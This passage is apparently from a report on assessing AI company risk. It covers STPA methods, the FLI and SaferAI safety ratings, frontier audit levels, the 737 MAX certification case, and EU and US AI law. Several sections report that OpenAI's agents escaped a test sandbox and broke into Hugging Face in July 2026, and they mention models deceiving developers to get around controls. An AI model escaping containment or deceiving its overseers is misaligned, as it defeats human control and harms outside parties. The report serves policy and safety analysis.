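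Tests of the methods have given mediocre results. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) examined STPA and two related methods. It measured whether the same people reached the same results when they repeated an analysis, and how well the risks they predicted matched a reference list. STPA produced the most risks, but both measures were weak to moderate for all three methods, with no statistically significant differences between the methods. Methods for explaining past accidents did little better. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) compared an expert's analysis with analyses made using AcciMap, CAST (the version of STAMP for accident investigations) and a newer method, and judged the agreement unsatisfactory.

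An expert's list is an imperfect standard, because a risk that isn't on it may still be real. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, had specialists review the "false alarms" that people had raised with another method of this family, and the specialists thought some might be credible risks. Still, the researchers who promote these methods don't dispute that evidence for their reliability and validity is lacking. Salmon, in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, lists this among the field's long-standing problems.

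Dallat and Salmon also found a partial remedy. People working alone did poorly, but when the researchers pooled their analyses, the results improved significantly. Simple arithmetic explains why. If each analyst has a 40 percent chance of noticing a given risk, and they work independently, the chance that at least one of five notices it is

1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92

This calculation has the same weakness as the one for the chat company's safeguards. Five analysts who work for the company may share its blind spots, as NASA's reviewers did, in which case the fifth will find very little that the others missed. Pooling the analysts' findings also means including every analyst's false alarms.

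No method can show that a list of scenarios is complete. Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, concedes that nobody can ensure completeness in a process that isn't mathematical, and claims only that a rigorous procedure reduces shortcuts and biases. A method biologists use to count fish can give a rough estimate of how many scenarios are missing. Suppose two teams analyse the company separately. One finds 60 scenarios, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so it probably found about half of all scenarios, which puts the total near 100. Together the teams found 80, so about 20 are missing. If both teams tend to overlook the same things, the true number is higher.

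The lack of a ranking causes the most trouble in practice. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help generate about 250 loss scenarios, then sorted them into 35 general types. They deliberately did not rank them, because estimates made from public documents would have seemed better founded than they were. That is a sensible choice for outsiders. But a company that can address only ten scenarios this year has to choose which ten, and if the analysts don't rank them, its managers will, perhaps by picking whatever is cheapest to fix.

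### From scenarios to numbers

Leveson offers a compromise, which she published in 2019. Leveson would keep the familiar grid of severity and likelihood, but judge likelihood by the strength of the available controls. She suggests four grades, where 1 is the strongest. For the chat company's early approvals, they might look like this:

| Grade | Kind of control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eliminate the cause | The board abolishes the launch bonus |
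| 2 | Make the cause less likely or limit it by design | The release software rejects any version with unfinished tests |
| 3 | Detect the problem and limit the damage | Engineers retest each version after release and withdraw it if it fails |
| 4 | Rely on training and procedures | The committee takes a course on the importance of testing |

This gives managers an order to work in and ranks a course low, which is probably right. But the grades aren't probabilities. Nobody knows whether a grade 3 control is twice or fifty times as good as a grade 4 one, so the result can't show whether the service lets through fewer than 1 harmful request in 1,000. The grade also reflects only how the control was designed. If a manager switches off the check in the release software before every launch, the control still gets grade 2.

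Leveson's evidence for the approach comes mostly from her own projects. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information improbable, but the STPA team found realistic ways for it to happen. In another case, a new naval vessel went into service on the basis of an official assessment, without regard to the STPA results. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine, and Leveson writes that the collision sounds like one of the STPA scenarios. She chose these examples herself, and she calls such evidence anecdotal.

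A company with records can go further and use the scenarios as a list of things to count. Suppose that the chat company looks through its last 40 releases and finds that the committee approved six of them before the testers had finished. As in the earlier example of skipped tests, the chance that a release has a broken filter is 1 in 20 without full testing and 1 in 200 with it. The chance for a release in general is then

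0.85 × 0.005 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.012

Early approvals make up 15 percent of the releases but account for almost two-thirds of the broken filters. Because there are only 40 releases, the true rate of early approval could plausibly be from 6 to 30 percent, which would put the chance of a broken filter between about 0.8 and 1.8 percent. This range is wide, but it is based on what the committee did.

Analysts can add such an action to an existing fault tree as a new event. Nuclear engineers in the United States already do this for digital control systems, using STPA to find unsafe commands that the original tree left out. Analysts could add a committee's unsafe approval in the same way, provided somebody keeps the records.

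The control structure also helps analysts find dependence between safeguards. If the same committee sets the timetable for the team that trains the model to refuse and the team that maintains the filter, an analyst has a specific reason to include "committee under pressure" as a shared cause of failure for both safeguards. A filter from an outside firm comes under a different part of the control structure, so the case for treating it as independent is stronger.

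Studying change over time requires another kind of model. Leveson applied STPA to the public water system in Ontario, Canada, including its managers and the government bodies that oversee it. She combined the control structure with system dynamics, the simulation of feedback loops that Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi later used for airlines, to study how safety might decline over the years. A similar model of the chat company could include the feedback loop in which a run of launches without incident makes the committee less careful. Its results would depend on how quickly people grow careless, which an STPA analysis does not estimate.

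## Can outsiders measure an AI company's safety culture and governance?

Unlike a company's own staff, its customers, insurers and regulators usually can't count how often a committee approves a release too early. They have to rely on what the company publishes, what it tells them when they ask, and what leaks out. Two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, have used this kind of evidence to rate AI developers. The ratings are a good way to find safeguards that a company hasn't even promised, but neither group has tested whether the ratings predict accidents.

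### What shows from outside

Published policies show what a company has promised, but it may do less than it promised or more than it publishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-made content, and worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of the model.

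Outsiders learn most from how a company assigns responsibilities when the arrangement reveals a weakness. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised OpenAI's policy for letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group, a committee that reviews risk reports. Outsiders can therefore conclude that the group can't be relied on to stop a launch the leaders want. Even if the policy gave the group the final decision, outsiders wouldn't know whether its members would dare to block a launch.

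A company can score relatively well on its whistleblowing rules and still silence critics. The Institute gave Meta's rules 4.7 out of 10, and the highest mark was Anthropic's 5.7. But Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

Such agreements also distort the evidence from departures. Resignations are most informative when the people leaving explain why, as some safety staff did at OpenAI. A company whose contracts forbid this may appear to have fewer problems than one that lets people talk. Incident reports have a similar weakness, since people who fear the consequences report less, as happened at Texas City.

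A lack of public retaliation cases can therefore be very weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose two companies in different countries each retaliate against two employees a year. If half of such cases become public in the first country, the chance that outsiders hear of neither is 0.5², or 25 percent. If 1 in 20 becomes public in the second, the chance is 0.95², or 90 percent.

Staff surveys come closest to measuring culture directly. The Institute's benchmark for good practice is an anonymised survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its evidence on the nine companies it rated includes no such survey. The nuclear industry, by contrast, surveyed staff at nearly all US plants in 2010.

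Even a published result would need care. Suppose that 60 percent of a company's staff feel safe raising concerns, and that 80 percent of them answer the survey, but only 40 percent of the others do. The share of favourable answers is

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.75

so the company passes the benchmark although its true figure is well below it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Institute has published its index since 2024. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey of the companies, with a cutoff of 3 June 2026. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling far more capable AI), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

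Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

In this table, the last two columns give the governance grade from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and whether the company answered the 2026 survey:

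| Company | Overall score, out of 4.3 | Risk assessment | Governance | Governance in 2025 | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | A− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C− | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.88 | F | F | D+ | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D− | Not rated | No |
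| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | C− | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D+ | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Not rated | No |

Governance makes up a sixth of the overall score. An indicator in the safety frameworks domain also covers risk governance, including culture. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, the governance domain and this indicator would together make up 5/24 of the score, or about 21 percent. Judging by the published grades, removing the governance domain would leave the nine companies in the same order.

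The governance domain is also narrower than its name suggests. One of its four indicators covers the company's legal structure, such as whether a body without a financial stake can appoint directors. The other three cover whistleblowing: how public the policy is, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. None of the four covers staffing, training, workload or bonuses, which mattered a great deal at Texas City. The Institute concedes that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure.

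The Institute's staff scored whistleblowing policies on 29 features, each from 0 to 10, and gave 0 where they found no information. All nine companies scored 0 for monitoring retaliation against whistleblowers for at least a year after an investigation. Anthropic got full marks on all four AI-specific features, such as protecting staff who report breaches of the company's own safety framework. An employee deciding whether to report a problem would find these details more useful than the overall grade.

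DeepSeek's governance grade fell from D+ to F in a year, although the Institute's evidence lists no reported case of retaliation there. Some reviewers found too little to evaluate at companies like this, while others gave some credit for the lack of reported cases. The lower grade could therefore reflect a change in the reviewers' judgement rather than in the company. Outsiders can't check this because the Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

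### SaferAI's reading of the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined a narrower subject in more detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. For SaferAI, they scored the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

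A criterion that a framework doesn't mention gets 0 percent, one it partly addresses gets 25, and one it fulfils to the highest standard gets 100. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic came first overall with 34 percent, and the median was 18:

| Company | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
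| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 16% |
| Amazon | 21% | 18% |
| Naver | 18% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
| Magic | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |

A company that copied the best governance commitment on each criterion from its competitors would score 75 percent, against a median of 20 percent, the largest such gap in any dimension. Seven of the 12 frameworks score 0 on internal audit, and eight score 0 on having an executive in charge of risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance is weak because companies have not adopted practices long used in other industries, such as risk committees and internal auditors. Analysing AI risk, by contrast, may require methods that nobody has invented yet.

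The culture scores are the weakest part of the study as a measure of culture, because a careful reader can score a company's written statements consistently without learning how anyone there behaves. NVIDIA got the highest mark, 75 percent, partly for a framework in which it promises to embed "risk-aware practices" in engineers' daily work. xAI got 50 percent, partly for writing that it might survey its employees about future developments in AI.

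SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second for governance. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and much of G42's score comes from things that are easy to check, such as a risk committee with four named posts and a commitment to annual external audits. Still, a framework is likely to do well on criteria favoured by people who helped write it.

The scores are also dated. Anthropic's score is for a May 2025 version of its safety policy. In February 2026, the company replaced that version with one that no longer promises to pause development unilaterally. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

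### Do the two ratings agree?

The two groups' ratings broadly agreed on governance in 2025. Of the five companies that both rated, Anthropic came first, OpenAI and xAI next, and Google DeepMind and Meta last, although xAI was only one point ahead of Meta in SaferAI's scores. This agreement is some evidence that the ratings are consistent, but much weaker evidence about the companies' practices, because both groups relied heavily on what the companies had written.

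The ratings also disagree on specific points. For a culture in which staff can speak up, Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75 percent and OpenAI 25 percent, because xAI's framework promised to protect whistleblowers while OpenAI's didn't rule out retaliation. On its list of 29 features, the Institute gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for its rules against retaliation and xAI 0. OpenAI had put its rules in a separate policy, which SaferAI deliberately didn't read. A customer who saw only one of the ratings could be misled about which company had the more detailed rules.

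### Paperwork and Western norms

One objection to such ratings is that they reward paperwork. The 2026 index offers some evidence of this, since the five companies that answered its survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with the score, that would happen by chance only 1 time in 126. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers also give reviewers evidence they wouldn't otherwise have. But companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer, so the pattern doesn't prove that the index measures only disclosure.

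SaferAI replies that companies ought to publish these commitments. If a framework scores badly, anyone who takes it at face value should conclude that the company's risk management is inadequate. This is a good reason for a regulator to demand a better document, but it doesn't help an analyst who needs the failure rate of a safeguard. Stelling and colleagues also admit that they may overrate companies that write detailed promises and then break them. They give the example of xAI, which promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report.

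The Institute considers benchmark results, past incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers as well as companies' promises. This is why Meta's reasonable whistleblowing rules didn't earn it a good governance grade. But the Institute still can't verify most of what companies tell it.

A second complaint is that the ratings apply Western corporate norms. Chinese companies answer mainly to binding rules and official standards, and publish fewer voluntary pledges. The Future of Life Institute tries to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain, and one of its reviewers works in Beijing. According to the winter edition of its *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), Chinese rules give companies there a stronger baseline than Western companies have on some indicators.

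That correction has little effect on the governance grade. The summary for that domain says only that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers. The 29 features come from international business standards and an EU directive, so they would miss any other way a Chinese company might have of getting an engineer's warning to someone who can act on it. Still, regional bias can't explain most of the results. The French company Mistral came last in the index, the American company xAI failed, and G42 scored higher on governance than every American company except Anthropic in SaferAI's study.

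### What the July break-in shows about the index

The Institute published its index in July 2026 and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month, but the break-in is much weaker evidence against the index than it looks.

OpenAI's lead was very small. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all got a C+, and OpenAI came first for its broader tests and its work with outside testers. The domain covers how thoroughly a company looks for dangerous abilities in its models. It has no indicator for whether the company keeps those models contained during the tests, and the July failure was a failure of containment.

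Thorough testing can even expose a company to more accidents. Suppose that one developer runs 10,000 tests of hacking ability a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape. Another runs 1,000 tests, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance. The probability of at least one escape during the year is

first developer: 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

second developer: 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.39

The first is five times as careful per test and still more likely to have an accident.

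Even if the index did claim to predict accidents, one accident would not show whether it works. Suppose a highly graded company has a 10 percent chance of a serious incident in a year if the index works, and a 20 percent chance if the index is useless. Someone who thinks both possibilities equally likely, and then sees such a company have an incident, should lower their confidence in the index from 50 percent to 33 percent. If the company instead goes a year without an incident, their confidence should rise only to 53 percent.

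The index's reviewers anticipated trouble, but their warnings don't show that the index distinguishes safe companies from dangerous ones. They warned that companies across the industry weren't examining the risks of using models internally. They also urged OpenAI to assess those risks before broad internal use, not afterwards, but they could be specific about OpenAI only because it was the one company that had disclosed when its external tests took place.

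A proper test would compare grades with later incidents at many companies, but there aren't enough companies. If the true correlation were about −0.3, similar to the strongest links between culture and later oversight in the nuclear survey, researchers would need about 85 companies for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and the index has nine. They would also have to exclude earlier incidents, which already count towards the grade, and adjust for more open companies disclosing more of their incidents.

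Researchers could test smaller predictions much sooner. Stelling and colleagues suggest studying whether companies with stronger commitments also have better documented practices. For example, a researcher could check whether companies that promise to publish test results with each new model do so more often than companies that make no such promise.

### Letting auditors in

An auditor with access to a company's records would have to guess less. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use non-public information to check developers' safety claims. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded a nonprofit called AVERI to promote the idea (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). Some of his co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain business if the proposal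 were adopted.

The proposal treats the company as the thing to audit, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might find the public chat service well protected and never see an internal version with fewer safeguards and more permissions. OpenAI's tests in July were a case of exactly this kind. To describe how far people can trust an audit, Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance:

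| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions of a model, selected documents and interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, with deeper access to models, records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews across departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
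| 3, high | Several years, with authority to examine any system or decision and to read internal safety messages | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The two higher levels aren't yet feasible.

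Brundage and colleagues include culture in the scope of an audit as part of governance, together with incident response and who is responsible for what. At the second level, auditors would ask staff how decisions are really made and compare the answers with the written policy. A dedicated assessment of safety culture appears only at the third level. It's hard to see why it should wait that long, since the main obstacles to the third level are technical, such as tracking all of a company's computing, while a culture assessment needs mostly interviews and questionnaires.

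Sampling records can reveal violations that auditors would miss by reading policies. In the earlier example, the chat company's policy forbids approving a release before the testers have finished, but its committee did so for six of its last 40 releases. Auditors at the first level might see only the policy. If they examine five releases at random, they have a 42 percent chance of seeing none of the six. If they examine 15, the chance drops to about 5 percent. These figures apply only if the auditors choose the releases. If the company chooses them, it could leave out all six, even from a sample of 15.

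Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to monitor fast-changing things such as filter settings continuously, and to examine culture and governance in depth less often. That schedule suits an organisation that changes slowly, but it would miss the rushed weeks before a launch, when the chat company's safeguards were at their worst, unless an auditor happened to be there.

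Audits have barely begun. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. METR's investigation of the July break-in was too narrow to count as an audit of OpenAI's management.

In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators into their companies. A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for this, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). A month later, Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* summarised a Reuters investigation that found both companies had tried to control what auditors could publish. Anthropic acknowledged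 approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

Some cuts to a published report are reasonable, since the full version could help thieves or competitors. But if a company can remove an unflattering finding about its managers, readers can't tell whether a favourable report has been censored. Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and giving the board the full version. In SaferAI's study, none of the 12 frameworks included a commitment to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

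Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported on 6 December that leading AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, with board reviews to follow in January. If the auditors look only at models, their work will be at roughly the first level, where an audit reveals little about the company as a whole.

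## How do law and regulation affect AI risk, and how can an assessment include them?

A company that volunteers for audits can later stop unless the law requires them. Anyone estimating how a company will behave therefore needs to know what the law will require and whether officials will enforce it. Most assessments of AI risk mention the law, but people use "legal risk" to mean several things, and the assessments usually leave out the one that matters most for public safety.

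### Fines, limits and prevented harm

A speed limit of 30 miles an hour outside a school shows how compliance risk, a legal limit and a law's effect on harm differ. A driver's compliance risk is the chance of breaking the law and the consequences for the driver. The number on the sign is the legal limit, the most danger the law allows. The law's effect on harm is the number of injuries it prevents. If the police stop patrolling the road, the driver's compliance risk falls but more children get hurt, even though the legal limit hasn't changed.

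Companies can estimate compliance risk with ordinary tools. If the chat company from the earlier examples sees a 5 percent chance of a $10 million fine, its expected loss is $500,000, which it can compare with the cost of a lawyer. This calculation leaves out harm to users. A service can be legal and still very dangerous if no rule covers what it does.

Legal limits also fit easily into a risk assessment, because the assessor only has to compare an estimate with them. For example, US guidance for airliners accepts a catastrophic failure only if engineers expect it no more than about once in a billion flight hours. In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues treat the categories of the EU's AI Act, then a draft, as looser limits, and compare them with a British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". On this reading, banned uses such as social scoring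 are intolerable, and spam filters are broadly acceptable. A use in between, such as screening job applicants, is tolerable once the provider has taken every precaution whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Risk assessments usually treat the law's effect on harm as fixed. Murray and colleagues, who estimate the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks, take the number of criminal groups largely from past incidents, so it already reflects how police and courts dealt with hackers in those years. Their model carries that effect into the future and has no variable for changing it. Measuring a developer's safeguards similarly builds in the law's effect if some of them exist only because a law requires them.

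### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. The final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020, describes how the aircraft had passed its safety review.

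The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before airlines can use it, and US law lets the FAA delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer. Boeing employees act on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of those who answered perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also had a commercial reason to present the aircraft as little changed, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

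The rules forbid any design in which a single fault could cause a catastrophic failure. But Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as less than catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would counter it within seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. According to the committee, several of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but it found no evidence that any of them told the agency. As with the overfilled tower at Texas City, an early judgement meant that the dangerous case did not get the scrutiny it needed.

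A small calculation with invented numbers shows what delegation can do. Suppose that a manufacturer's engineers overlook 1 dangerous flaw in 10, and that a government reviewer overlooks 1 in 5 of the flaws that get that far. The share that gets past both is

0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

Now suppose the agency delegates 80 percent of its reviews to the manufacturer's employees, who share the engineers' assumptions and overlook 9 in 10 of the remaining flaws:

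0.1 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.076

Nearly four times as many flaws get through, although every part of the aircraft still gets two reviews on paper. The law could be worded identically in both cases, since the agency decides how much to delegate. But delegation isn't always a mistake, because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than officials do, and US airlines had gone about nine years without a fatal crash under the same system.

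After the first crash, the FAA's analysts also estimated the risk, and found that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after the estimate. An assessor who assumed that a regulator would ground an aircraft because of such an estimate would have been wrong.

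Boeing's compliance risk looks different from this. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to resolve a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA about MCAS. The criminal penalty was about a tenth of that, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines.

### Why a law's effect doesn't stay fixed

Laws prevent harm mostly through the consequences people expect for breaking them, so their effect depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Suppose that finishing its safety tests would delay a developer's launch by a week and cost it $20 million. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so if officials have an even chance of finding out, the expected fine for skipping the tests is at most $500,000, far less than the $20 million saved. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer with $20 billion in annual sales could be fined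 up to 3 percent of that, or $600 million. A 10 percent chance of the full fine makes the expected fine $60 million, and skipping the tests would save money only if that chance were below about 3 percent. Developers may also have reasons other than money to finish their tests.

Inspections can matter more than penalties because they can find a weakness before anyone gets hurt. But they depend on budgets and staff, which can shrink even if the law doesn't change.

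The law can change during the period that an assessment covers. Congress expanded the FAA's delegation to manufacturers less than four weeks before the first 737 MAX crash, then tightened the FAA's oversight in December 2020. Lawsuits add more uncertainty. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) describes a suit that xAI filed in the last days of December 2025 to block a state law due to take effect in January, so anyone assessing AI developers that week could not have known whether the law would apply.

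Lawmakers may respond to the assessment itself, which is the most awkward problem for a forecaster. If a published estimate alarms them and they tighten the rules, the harm may never happen, and the estimate will look too high. A reassuring estimate can lead to looser rules, and US nuclear regulators have used risk assessments to relax requirements. Companies also influence the rules. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

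### What the European rules require

Three bodies of law now apply, or soon will, to the companies that build the most advanced models:

| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
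| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models, together with a statement by the experts who led the drafting.

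Measure 3.3 of the Code requires developers to model each systemic risk, starting from scenarios and using methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The Code doesn't define the state of the art, and Jackson and colleagues report that specialists haven't agreed on what it is. Measure 3.4 requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do so in words, such as "moderate". The Code also doesn't set a legal limit like the one for airliners. Each developer defines its own risk tiers, mainly by what its models can do, and must justify treating the risk as acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, partly in case someone circumvents or switches off a safeguard.

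Commitment 8 requires a developer to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, and to give those responsible the staff, money, information and computing power they need. One way to comply includes putting an executive in charge of monitoring risk who doesn't also run research or products. Most of the frameworks that SaferAI rated named no executive in charge of risk, so appointing one would be a change for many developers.

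The Code also requires a "healthy risk culture". Its examples of good signs include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns. The Code sets no threshold for either, and because they are only examples, a developer could satisfy it without running a survey.

The Code keeps all this separate from the risk estimate. Measures 3.3 and 3.4 list the information that a developer must take into account, such as test results, past incidents and monitoring after release. The lists don't include what the developer knows about its own staffing, responsibilities or culture under Commitment 8. They are minimum lists, so a developer could add that information, and the EU's AI Office could encourage this without any change to the law. A developer must also report the foreseeable conditions under which its case for an acceptable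 risk would no longer hold, and these could reasonably include a shortage of safety staff.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its powers include demanding information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It is less clear whether the Commission has enough staff. In 2025 the experts who drafted the chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They assumed that the duties would apply to between five and 15 companies, or roughly seven to 20 officials per company. But they warned that hundreds of models might soon cross the Act's threshold for computing power. If 300 models did, there would be one official for every three models.

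The Act has separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and border control. The main ones should have applied from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hiring system causes four serious errors a year without these duties and two with them. For the two years from August 2026, an assessor who trusted the original date would have predicted four errors. With the duties arriving after 16 months, the figure is

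(16/12) × 4 + (8/12) × 2 = 6.7

The system and its owner are the same in both calculations.

### What the American states require

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, this definition sets a consequence but no probability. Developers must assess such risks, but the law doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe may be before they have to stop.

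New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

SB 53 mostly holds developers to their own promises, so its effect depends on what they promise. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had disputed an earlier accusation of this kind (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*). A developer can avoid such disputes and reduce its compliance risk by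 keeping its promises or by making vaguer ones, but making them vaguer does not improve safety.

Late amendments also limited which whistleblowers the law protects, as Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) describes. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed escaped agents would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

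### The legal response to the July break-in

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Under the statute, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls is also reportable, but only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

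Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, now calls SB 53's narrower coverage a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted lawmakers to "expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). An assessor who treated the law as fixed in June would have missed how quickly an accident can change the politics.

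Despite the gap in SB 53, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames OpenAI's internal culture as well as its test environment. Bonta wrote in a newsletter that the company had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (quoted in The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*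 announced that fifteen states have separately demanded more transparency from the company.

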